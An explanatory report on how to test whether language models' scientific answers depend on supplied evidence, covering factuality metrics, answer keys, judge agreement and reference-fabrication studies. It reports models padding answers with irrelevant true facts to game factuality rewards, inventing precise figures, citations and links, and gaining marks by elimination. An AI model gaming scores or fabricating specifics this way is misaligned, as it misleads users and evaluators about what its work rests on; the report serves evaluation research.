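# Evaluating whether language models' scientific answers rest on verifiable evidence

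## What it means for an answer to rest on evidence

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text. Scientists now use them to answer questions about published research and to analyse data. Many current systems work as agents, meaning the model writes code, runs it, reads the output and chooses its next step. Developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A high score means most of the answers were right, but it doesn't show whether the model worked each one out from the data it received, already knew it, or guessed.

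An answer has evidence grounding when the evidence available in that run determined it, so that different evidence would have led to a different answer. Zhang and Li (2026) use the term in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* for agents that analyse biological data. The issue hardly arose with early systems. DENDRAL, one of the first AI programs to produce a scientific result, worked from explicit rules, and a chemist could inspect every inference. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) contrasts DENDRAL with today's agents, whose behaviour comes from statistical regularities in their training text and whose benchmarks record whether they succeed but not how or why.

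### How a model reaches an answer

Recall means answering from what the model learned in training, without using data or sources supplied or looked up for the question. Someone writing a benchmark can't safely assume that a model does or doesn't know an answer. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models only the names of the input and output variables in 118 research problems and asked for the best published formula. They counted a formula as recalled when at least three of a model's five attempts matched its structure. Of the formulas, 11 were recalled by every model and 46 by none. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recalled 44.1%.

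Retrieval brings in outside documents before, during or after the model writes its answer, and the order matters. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), found 126 approaches that draw on external sources. In 58% of them, the system fetches documents first and the model writes from them. In 20% the user supplies the documents, and in 4% the model looks things up while writing. In the remaining 18%, the model writes an answer and the system then searches for sources that fit it. Those sources play no part in the first draft, although some systems revise the draft afterwards.

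An answer can also come from analysis of supplied data, where the agent receives a file, runs code on it and reads the results. The data can affect the final answer only through those results, but the agent can draw on what the model learned in training at any point. The two sources therefore mix easily, and an agent can load the right file, run a sensible analysis and still give the answer it would have given without the data.

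Models can also reach the correct answer to a multiple-choice question by elimination. Zhang and Li asked agents which of four genes researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The correct answer was PECAM1, which they deleted from one version of the dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks.

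### Why the route matters

A reader can check an answer that rests on evidence. If the answer comes with the file and the calculation, or with the paper and the passage, the reader can repeat the step and find any mistake. When a model answers from memory, the reader has nothing to repeat and must either trust the model or work out the answer from scratch.

Evidence can also lead to an accurate answer that textbook knowledge doesn't supply. One of the 46 formulas that no model could recall describes the efficiency of chillers, the machines that cool large buildings. GPT-5.5 fitted a new formula to the data and scored 0.81 on a scale where the best published formula scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. It could not have produced this formula by recall, although, as Huang and colleagues point out, a good fit does not prove that the formula captures the mechanism.

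Textbook knowledge can also be wrong for the case at hand. Huang and colleagues built simulators that followed altered versions of published laws and let models run experiments on them. One simulator used a variant of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light. All fourteen models recovered the published form, and none found the full law that generated the data. Across the benchmark, models recovered the published form in 92% of cases when every model knew the formula and in 61% when none did. Knowing the formula did not help them find the full altered law, which they recovered in only 12 to 13% of cases either way.

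Prior beliefs can also bias a data analysis. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents synthetic health records in which an exposure raised the rate of throat cancer, and changed only the exposure's label. The agents concluded most often that the exposure causes cancer when it was labeled alcohol, less often when it was an unnamed "exposure X", and least often when it was labeled COVID-19 vaccination. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a similar split, but in that study the researchers assigned the agents opposing beliefs.

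A good analyst can use knowledge from outside the dataset. Yang grants that prior knowledge can lead to a better answer, and a biologist who sees a dataset contradict settled biology is right to suspect the dataset. But people often give a model a dataset to learn what that dataset shows. If the model's prior beliefs determine the answer and nobody can see that they did, the user hasn't learned what the dataset shows.

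### Five properties that people run together

When someone calls an answer "well supported", they may mean any of the following:

- The answer is correct: what it claims is true.
- It is specific: it commits to something narrow enough to settle the question that the user asked.
- Its references exist. An identifier, meaning a code that points to one record, such as a PubMed number or a dataset accession, resolves when looking it up leads to an existing record.
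- Its references support it: the source, read by itself, shows the claim to be true.
- It depends on the evidence: different evidence would have changed it.

Each of these properties can occur without the others, except that a reference has to exist before it can support anything. If a model is asked for the capital of Uganda and replies "a large city in East Africa", the answer is correct but not specific, while "Entebbe" is specific but wrong. A PubMed number can belong to a real paper on a different subject, which makes it a wrong-paper citation.

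A model can cite the right evidence and still give a wrong answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tested a small, older model on 7,405 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Its citations matched the documents containing the relevant facts with an average score of 71.55%, but only 53.53% of its answers were marked correct. Part of the gap probably comes from strict string matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently. The rest comes from wrong answers that cite the right documents.

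It is hardest to tell whether a model used the document it cites. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a user asking a medical system about drug interactions. Suppose the model recalls the answer and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. A reader who follows the link will find the claim confirmed, even though the document contributed nothing to the answer. The text would look the same if the model had used the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as "faithful" if the document supports the statement and the model causally relied on the document to produce it.

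Researchers disagree about how to detect such reliance. Van Dort and Heuss argue for examining the model's internal computation. Faizan and Alharthi instead removed one document at a time and had the model answer again. For a question about whether two film directors shared a nationality, the citations passed every check, but removing one of the cited documents barely changed the output, while removing any one of seven uncited documents did change it. Their cut-off for influence depends on the other documents retrieved for the same question, so a single label of a document as influential or not is rough. A more basic problem with removal is that a model that did use a document may write the same sentence from memory once the document is gone.

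Evidence grounding avoids part of this dispute because it concerns only how the answer responds to changed evidence, not the agent's internal reasoning. Zhang and Li measure it with a score called evidence-grounded accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the agent also reacts when the evidence is removed and changes its answer to match when the evidence is reversed. An answer can depend on the data and still be wrong, as when an agent reads the correct column but makes an arithmetic error.

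### An invented example

This example and the gene in it are invented. A user gives a model a file, lung_cells.h5ad, with measurements from 12,000 human lung cells. Each row is a cell, labeled with its cell type, and each column records how strongly the cells express one gene, meaning how many RNA copies of it they make. The user asks, "Which cell type in this dataset expresses VELN2 most strongly?" In this file, pericytes, the cells that wrap around the smallest blood vessels, have the highest average expression, although textbooks associate VELN2 with smooth muscle. The rest of this report refers to the five answers below by letter.

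- Answer A: "VELN2 encodes a membrane protein involved in calcium balance. It is active in several tissues and plays a part in the contraction of blood vessels."
- Answer B: "Smooth muscle cells, pericytes or fibroblasts."
- Answer C: "It may be pericytes, although expression varies with donor, tissue handling and cell labelling, and one could not say so with confidence without further study."
- Answer D: "Pericytes", followed by a PubMed number. The number resolves to a real paper, about sleep among night-shift nurses.
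- Answer E: "Pericytes. In lung_cells.h5ad their mean log-normalised expression of VELN2 is 2.41. Smooth muscle cells come next, at 1.37."

(Log-normalised values adjust for how much RNA the instrument captured from each cell and compress the large ones.)

Everything in answer A may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. Answer B names the right cell type along with two wrong ones. Answer C names the right one but partly takes it back, and answer D names it but cites an irrelevant reference. Answer E gives a reader enough detail to recompute the figure in a minute. Even so, its wording cannot prove that the data determined the answer, since a model can write a file name and a plausible number without opening the file.

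### Answer keys, judges and agreement beyond chance

A benchmark needs a reference answer, called the answer key, to grade such answers against. For the invented question, the key is "pericytes". A grader who has only that word will pass both D and E, will probably pass C, and will need a rule for B.

BAISBench, the source of the tendon question, takes the answer keys for its 193 multiple-choice questions from the conclusions of 41 published studies. Zhang and Li found 22 questions that could be decided by a single statistic computed from the supplied files, and for four of those the files did not support the key. In one, a different gene marked the cell type more strongly than the gene in the key. On these four questions, an agent that remembers the paper scores higher than one that analyses the files correctly. *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics*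 (2026) avoids this problem by computing the keys to its 755 questions about solar cells directly from device records. It asks for a median only when the median is based on at least 15 devices from at least five papers.

A key of one word is easy to match. Longer answers need a reader, and because human readers are slow and expensive, researchers often use a judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. They then check the judge against human experts. The obvious measure is the share of answers on which the two agree, but raw agreement flatters a judge whenever most answers deserve the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

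$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader awards each grade. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains that the numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

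In an invented case with 100 answers, a biologist and the judge each accept 80 and reject 20. Both accept the same 74 answers and both reject the same 14, so they agree on 88 and $p_o$ is 0.88. By chance they would both accept with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both reject with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. A judge that accepted every answer would still agree with the biologist on 80 of the 100, but its kappa would be 0.

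With real judges, the correction can be small or large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human labels. On a test of answer pairs, each with one better and one worse answer, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time and had a kappa of 0.879. Huang and colleagues report 0.82 for the judge that checked the scientific validity of their models' formulas, compared with the majority view of five experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, with a median of 0.78. All these figures measure agreement with people, so a judge can score well and still share any blind spots those people have.

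## Telling a specific answer from a generic one

Answer A in the lung example contains nothing false, so a grader who looks only for errors will pass it. To mark it down, the grader has to measure how specific the answer's claims are and whether those specifics are relevant to the question. Most published methods start by splitting the answer into small claims and counting them. This helps locate errors but can also reward generic text.

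### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. *FActScore* (2023) therefore scores "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. A language model splits the answer into these facts, a second step compares each one with a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of facts the source supports. Answer E splits into three atomic facts: pericytes have the highest mean expression of VELN2 in the file, that mean is 2.41, and smooth muscle cells come next at 1.37.

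*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, states the method's assumption that every fact matters equally. The method also measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one small model with five published factuality methods. The version with the highest precision on biographies wrote one short sentence per person, with 0.4 supported claims on average.

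SAFE, a 2024 successor, extended the method beyond biographies and added a measure of recall. It came with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that both FActScore and SAFE extracted every statement, including ones nobody needs to check, such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. Annotators who compared the two sets of claims preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

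To check a claim, VeriScore runs it as a web search and gives a model up to ten results. When people checked 320 claims this way, the results supported 55% and contradicted fewer than 3%. The rest were undecided, and VeriScore counts those as unsupported. The procedure is also slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), an average response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and takes about 60 calls to models and search engines. Researchers still use VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) has it as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

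Splitting an answer into separate claims is more useful for finding mistakes than for ranking answers. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, split medical answers into a median of seven facts and checked each fact against clinical guidelines. Their system rarely flagged a correct fact. It caught 78% of the wrong facts in the question set used to tune it, and 46 to 52% in three other sets.

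### The F1@K score and its padding problem

SAFE and VeriScore combine precision and recall in a score called F1@K. Let $T$ be the number of claims in an answer, $S$ the number that the evidence supports, and $K$ the number of supported claims that earns full recall:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If $S$ is zero, the score is zero. Nobody can list every fact a good answer might contain, so $K$ stands in for the length of that list. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims across the responses of all the models under test. In the original experiments, $K$ ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot requests to 32 for LongFact.

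With $K$ = 10, the VELN2 question shows what goes wrong:

| Answer | Supported / total claims | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true textbook facts about VELN2 and the lung | 20 / 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer E: three true facts about the file | 3 / 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Answer E plus seven textbook facts | 10 / 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Smooth muscle cells", which is wrong, plus 19 textbook facts | 19 / 20 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

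The textbook answer gets full marks without naming a cell type, and a wrong answer surrounded by true background scores more than twice as much as answer E. This happens because the formula counts any true claim, whether or not it bears on the user's question. Even answer E's score of 0.46 assumes a checker that can open lung_cells.h5ad. A checker limited to web search would find no support for any of the three claims, and answer E would score zero.

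Scores also depend heavily on the choice of $K$. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 on LongFact with $K$ at 64 and 66.4 with $K$ at 178. When Amatya and colleagues changed only the pool of models that supplied the median, scores for identical responses moved by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models learn to pad when training rewards it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe a model from an early training run that was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They point out that a model reciting the same Wikipedia article in response to every question would score very highly on both factuality and detail. To prevent this, they add a bonus to the reward when a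 judge prefers the model's response to one from a reference model.

It is unclear how much that bonus helps. Amatya and colleagues trained their model with and without it for about a tenth of the original training length and found no measurable benefit. The total reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Every version of their model that answered at length included such claims in roughly two fifths of its long responses. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so the rate may differ in larger ones.

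### Weighing claims by their bearing on the question

*A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) treats accuracy and relevance as separate values. Relevance ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the problem under study, so a claim can be accurate and have zero relevance. Answer A is such a claim, and a single score that combines the two values hides its lack of relevance.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a score can miss when it weights all claims equally. The researchers had GPT-4o either delete or falsify the most important piece of information in model answers to 6,733 questions. For questions with one right answer, deleting that information changed the average FActScore from 82.58 to 82.75, and falsifying it lowered the score only to 76.63.

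A model then labeled each claim as vital, okay or less important, and only the vital claims counted toward the scores. Precision fell from 72.81 to 48.73 when the key information was false but barely changed when it was missing, because precision covers only the claims an answer makes. Recall, measured against vital facts drawn from source documents, fell from 52.44 to 27.45 when the key information was missing. A grader therefore needs a list of what an answer should contain to catch a generic one.

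Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build such a list automatically and use it in place of a fixed $K$. They retrieve documents for the question and extract facts from them. A judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. Those ratings give each fact $f_k$ a weight $w_k$, and recall becomes

$$R^{w} = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k \, c_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

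where $c_k$ is 1 if the answer covers fact $f_k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the list for VELN2 holds the key fact about pericytes, with weight 1, and four background facts with weight 0.25 each. Without weights, an answer with only the background would get 0.8 and one with only the key fact 0.2. With weights, both get 0.5. That is better, but the generic answer still ties with the useful one unless the weights are steeper.

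Jafari and colleagues draw their list of key facts from existing documents, which won't contain unpublished findings. For a question about a user's own file, someone has to compute the key facts from the file. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights a claim by how many strong models mention it in their own answers. That would be worse here, because models that haven't seen the file will tend to agree on smooth muscle.

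Relevance filters also make mistakes. In an audit of 300 claims, Amatya and colleagues found that their filter correctly judged 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Filtering lowered measured precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions, and they treat these drops as upper bounds.

Another option is to score the response as a whole instead of counting claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model with 1 if nothing in its response contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Padding doesn't increase the reward, and the trained model made fewer false claims while keeping nearly as many correct ones. As a grading rule, though, this would give answer A full marks.

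### Grading the level of detail

A question can have several correct answers that differ in detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built an evaluation method called GRANOLA QA on this idea. In their benchmark, GRANOLA-EQ, each of roughly 12,000 questions has an ordered set of correct answers, from most to least specific. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness depends on the most specific level $i$ that it matches:

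$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda (i-1)}$$

The grader chooses $\lambda$, which sets how quickly credit falls. For the VELN2 question, the levels could be "pericytes", then "mural cells" (the group that includes pericytes and vascular smooth muscle cells), then "cells of the blood vessel wall". With $\lambda$ = 1, these answers earn 1, 0.37 and 0.14.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that coarse answers are easier to guess. In this case, "mural cells" also covers both the textbook answer and the one in the file, so partial credit for it would reward a model that recalled the textbook answer without opening the file.

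A question can also demand a detail that general knowledge doesn't supply. Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro generate 6,211 questions about individual papers. Some ask for a single stated fact, such as the sample size, and others need a quantity worked out from numbers in different sections. A general remark about sample sizes can't answer the first kind. For VELN2, a criterion could require the mean expression in pericytes to within 0.01 of 2.41, which only answer E meets. The question should then request that figure, because a user who asked only for a cell type has a complete answer in "pericytes". The criterion must also state the value, since one that merely requires "a number" rewards invention. (How reliably judges apply such checklists is a separate matter.)

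### The swap test

A quicker check is to imagine using the answer for a similar question, changing only the names that the original question supplied. If the answer would work equally well there, it is generic. The similar question could name a different gene, or it could keep VELN2 but refer to a different lung dataset.

Answer A would suit many genes that are active in blood vessels and would need no change for a different dataset. The second half of answer C, about donors, tissue handling and cell labelling, would suit almost any gene and cell type. Answer E fits neither sister question because its figures describe one gene in one file.

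Published methods apply similar reasoning to parts of the problem. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if it could come from the question with the name blanked out, as "Earth" could for "Where was [X] born?". Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, do something similar for single claims, after finding that models could exceed 80% factual precision by repeating obvious facts about a person. They list statements $H$ that hold for almost anyone, such as "X is a person" and "X exists", and weight each claim $c$ by how surprising it remains once those are known:

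$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

A claim that is 99% likely given those statements gets a weight of 0.01, and one that is 1% likely gets 4.6. The method also drops claims that repeat one another.

Shuffling answers among questions and scoring them again can also test a grader. A grader that measures relevance should give much lower scores, but F1@K would hardly change because the claims would still be true.

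The result depends on the choice of sister question. If two genes both peak in pericytes, for example, the correct answer for one is also correct for the other. Using several sister questions with different known answers reduces this problem. The test still can't detect invented answers, because a made-up figure for VELN2 in this file is as specific to the question as the real one.

### False specificity

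Suppose a model never opens the file and writes, "Pericytes. In lung_cells.h5ad their mean log-normalised expression of VELN2 is 2.87." The cell type is right, but the number is invented. Most readers will trust this answer more than the single word "Pericytes" because a number with two decimal places looks calculated. This is false specificity, where exact detail makes an unchecked claim look checked.

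Yona and colleagues report that in late 2023 ChatGPT, asked several times when the economist Mark Bils was born, answered March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. The year was right, but every date was wrong. On their benchmark, Google's PaLM 2 models seldom gave a less specific answer on their own, so accepting such answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 points when the researchers sampled several answers and had a model state what they had in common. The models could often give the less specific fact correctly but added false details. Repeated sampling exposes such details only if they vary between answers.

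Newer models still produce details that fail a check, and judges can miss them. Imran and Solanky tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 of their questions. A judge, instructed to give a 5 only to answers with "no fabricated specifics", gave the models average scores between 4.7 and 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. But a text search of the papers found only 70 to 85% of the passages the models quoted. Some of the missing passages may be paraphrases or may have been lost through faulty text extraction, but the judge's scores barely reflected the problem. The judge compared each response with an expected answer, and could therefore miss invented details that the expected answer didn't cover.

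The wording of the marking scheme can make this worse. In ResearchQA, an answer loses one point out of five for a misstated number that is close to correct, because this counts as a minor inaccuracy. That is reasonable when the number is incidental, but in a question about a dataset, the number may be the only evidence that the model did the analysis. A grader with the file can easily refute 2.87 by recomputing the mean in one line of code, but could not use the file to refute answer A.

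## Checking that identifiers and references exist

References need checking because a model generates identifiers piece by piece, like any other text, and can produce a PubMed number of the right length that belongs to no paper or to the wrong one. Anyone can look up a reference, whereas checking an invented mean of 2.87 requires the user's file.

### The look-up, step by step

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, checked references in four steps:

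1. Extract the title, authors, journal, year and identifier from the model's answer. The identifier is a PubMed number or a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article.
2. Search for the title in four indexes of published work (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar) and look up the identifier separately.
3. Compare the record with what the model wrote.
4. Assign the reference to a category, such as "verifiable" or "fabricated".

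The third step needs a rule for titles, because models and databases differ over capitals and punctuation. Topaz and colleagues removed these differences and then computed a similarity ratio:

$$r = \frac{2M}{L_1 + L_2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of characters in the stretches of text that the two titles share, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the titles. Records with a ratio of 0.90 or more became candidates, and a person reviewed each one. Suppose a model cites "VELN2 marks pericytes in the human lung". A different paper with "rat" in place of "human" would score 0.92 and become a candidate, so the reviewer would have to reject it. If the real paper is called "Pericytes of the human lung express VELN2", the ratio is 0.63 and the look-up misses it.

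Authors had to match in order, by surname and first initial. A model could shorten the list with "et al.", but a correct first author followed by invented coauthors counted as an error.

None of these steps needs a judge, because the software compares two strings and gives the same result every time, and a person settles the close cases. A judge without access to a database can only assess whether a reference looks plausible, and invented references look plausible too. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) found in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* that judges rated fabricated citations as valid for this reason.

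Some checkers combine the comparisons into one score. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) gives the title up to 60 points and the authors and year up to 20 each, and measures title similarity by the share of words the two titles have in common. A reference with 80 or more points is "confirmed" and one with 65 to 79 is "probable". The reworded VELN2 title would get 73 points if its authors and year were right, so this score penalizes changes in word order less. It also penalizes invented authors less, because a real title and the right year are enough to reach 80.

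### What a failed look-up can mean

A work that a search fails to find may still exist. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that their "fabricated" category could include real works that no index covers or whose titles the model reworded heavily. Searching widely reduces this problem; OpenAlex alone turned up 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature.

Naser had a model with web search recheck samples from each group. All 75 confirmed references were real, as were 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 that the look-up had marked as invented. Naser counted every reference scoring below 80 points as fabricated, so the published rates, which run from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, are somewhat too high.

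False alarms are more common when checking reference lists from published papers, because these also include reports, news stories and websites. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references and failed to match 4.9% of them at the first attempt. Most of the failures they inspected were non-academic sources or titles that the software had extracted badly. After they used a language model to filter out non-academic sources and extracted the titles again, 1.54% remained unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a title if several papers cited it. This rule avoids flagging obscure works, but it would also accept an invented reference once other authors had copied it.

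Zhao and colleagues treat the share of references that went unmatched before language models came into wide use as their method's error rate, and count only the increase above it. They don't try to decide which of the remaining references are invented. A benchmark can measure its own look-up's error rate in a similar way, by running references known to be real through it and counting how many it fails to match.

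### Twenty-six models asked for a missing reference

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields and removed one reference from each. They asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference in full. The models had no web search and could answer only by recall. The study classified 24,518 responses:

| Category | Title in an index? | Identifier leads to the same paper? | Share of responses |
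|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Yes | Yes | 30.9% |
| Partial match | Yes | No | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | No | Not applicable | 55.4% |
| Declined | No reference given | Not applicable | 1.7% |

Only 14.9% of responses were correct in every field, meaning they were verifiable and had the right journal, year and authors. The five models released in 2026 did better: 35.3% of their responses were fabricated and 31.8% were correct in every field. The averages depend heavily on the choice of models. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references and produced no verifiable ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the highest share of any model.

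Even verifiable references often list the wrong authors. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of those that named individual authors. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same share of verifiable references, 77.6% and 76.6%, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in 28.7%. A checker that compared only titles and years would have rated the two models about equally.

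In one of the partial matches, a model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that the team had found in print, so they could test whether models were repeating published fabrications. The models generally made up new references instead. The new titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the printed ones, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

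The models took the test without web search, which many systems now have, so it was harder than ordinary use in that respect. But any real paper counted as verifiable, even if it didn't support the passage, which made the test easier.

Fabrication rates also depend on how recent the requested work is. Naser asked ten models for "recent and influential" references and for "seminal and foundational" ones, and every model fabricated more often when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Newer papers have had less time to appear in training data. A newer model may therefore do better partly because its training data ends later, which complicates comparisons between models.

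### How refusals change the fabrication rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses. It also declined 52.1% of the requests, with a statement that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decline 521 and answer 479, and 102 of those answers would be fabricated. Its fabrication rate among answers is therefore

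$$\frac{0.102}{1 - 0.521} = \frac{0.102}{0.479} \approx 0.213$$

or 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of all its responses and declined fewer than 3%, so its rate among answers can be at most about 13.4%. Opus 4.8 looks better than Sonnet 4.5 by the first measure and worse by the second.

The 10.2% rate is the share of requests that end in an invented reference, so it is the one to use when deciding whether to let a model fill in references. The 21.3% rate applies to a reference the model has already supplied. A study that reports either rate should also report the refusal rate, because a model could reach a very low fabrication rate by declining nearly every request.

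Even the second comparison is imperfect. Opus 4.8 answered about half the requests and Sonnet 4.5 almost all of them. If Opus declined the harder ones, 21.3% understates how often it would fabricate if made to answer everything. Refusals on this scale were rare: Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of requests, and each of the other models fewer than 3%. (How much credit a refusal deserves is a separate question.)

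### Web addresses that never existed

A system with web search could copy every address from a page it had opened, but many systems evidently don't. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in reports by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. They sent a request to each address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, which means the page once existed, and as invented if it had none.

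Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were invented. Together, the two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. Most of that difference comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which invented 13.3% of its links and produced nearly three quarters of the two agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than most of the simpler systems, so the result is weak evidence about deep research agents in general.

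The mix of stale and invented links hints at how a system produced them. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale, which fits a system that retrieved real pages from an outdated index. Four of OpenAI's simpler search systems had no stale links, so all their dead links counted as invented. That would fit a system that writes addresses from memory, though each of the four supplied only about 300 to 400 links.

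A link checker can make mistakes. Many academic publishers block automated requests, which affected between 6.6% and 17.0% of links in a second set of questions, depending on the model. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of the blocked pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. A checker that treated them as dead would penalise a model for citing journals. The archive is also incomplete, so a page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds overall, but missing pages in the archive raise them.

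Invented links are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged. Between 10% and 20% of the links that the three larger models proposed remained unclassified because of paywalls, blocks and time-outs.

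### PubMed numbers that lead to the wrong paper

Telling a model to cite a source for every claim can make matters worse. Ahmed and colleagues wrote 36 clinical scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases and told three models to give a PubMed ID for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different IDs. Of these, 5.9% did not exist, 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 15.3% belonged to papers on neuromuscular disease. The share belonging to papers on neuromuscular disease was 11.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10.4% for DeepSeek-V3.

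Checking only whether each PubMed number leads to a real paper would have passed 94% of the numbers Opus gave. A made-up number will usually pass this check because PubMed assigns numbers more or less in sequence, so most numbers below the newest one belong to some paper. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a clinician who spot-checks such a number will find a real paper and may not notice that it is about something else. They built a competing system and so may have an interest in this result, but anyone can repeat the look-up.

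Requiring a title with every identifier number would help graders catch citations to the wrong paper. Answer D in the lung example gives only a PubMed number, which passes an existence check because it resolves, but the paper is about night-shift nurses. If the model also had to give the title, a grader could see either that it didn't match the record or that the paper was on the wrong subject. This would catch the most obvious wrong citations without anyone reading the papers, but it can't show that a paper on the right subject supports the claim.

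Models in these experiments gave few or no citations when they weren't asked for them. GPT-5.4 supplied no PubMed numbers for the 36 scenarios, and GPT-4.1 supplied two, both for papers in unrelated fields. Naser found no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for any. When a benchmark requires identifiers from a system that cannot look them up, the system is therefore likely to invent them, and the benchmark then counts those inventions.

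### Codes that a model has to memorise or look up

Scientific answers also use codes from ontologies, which are standard lists that give each term a code. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) covers the signs and symptoms of disease, and the Gene Ontology (GO) covers what gene products do and where in the cell they are found. In HPO, tremor is HP:0001337 and ataxia is HP:0001251. A model can't work out these codes from the terms, so it must either have memorised them or look them up. Gene symbols, by contrast, usually abbreviate a name, as TP53 does for tumor protein p53.

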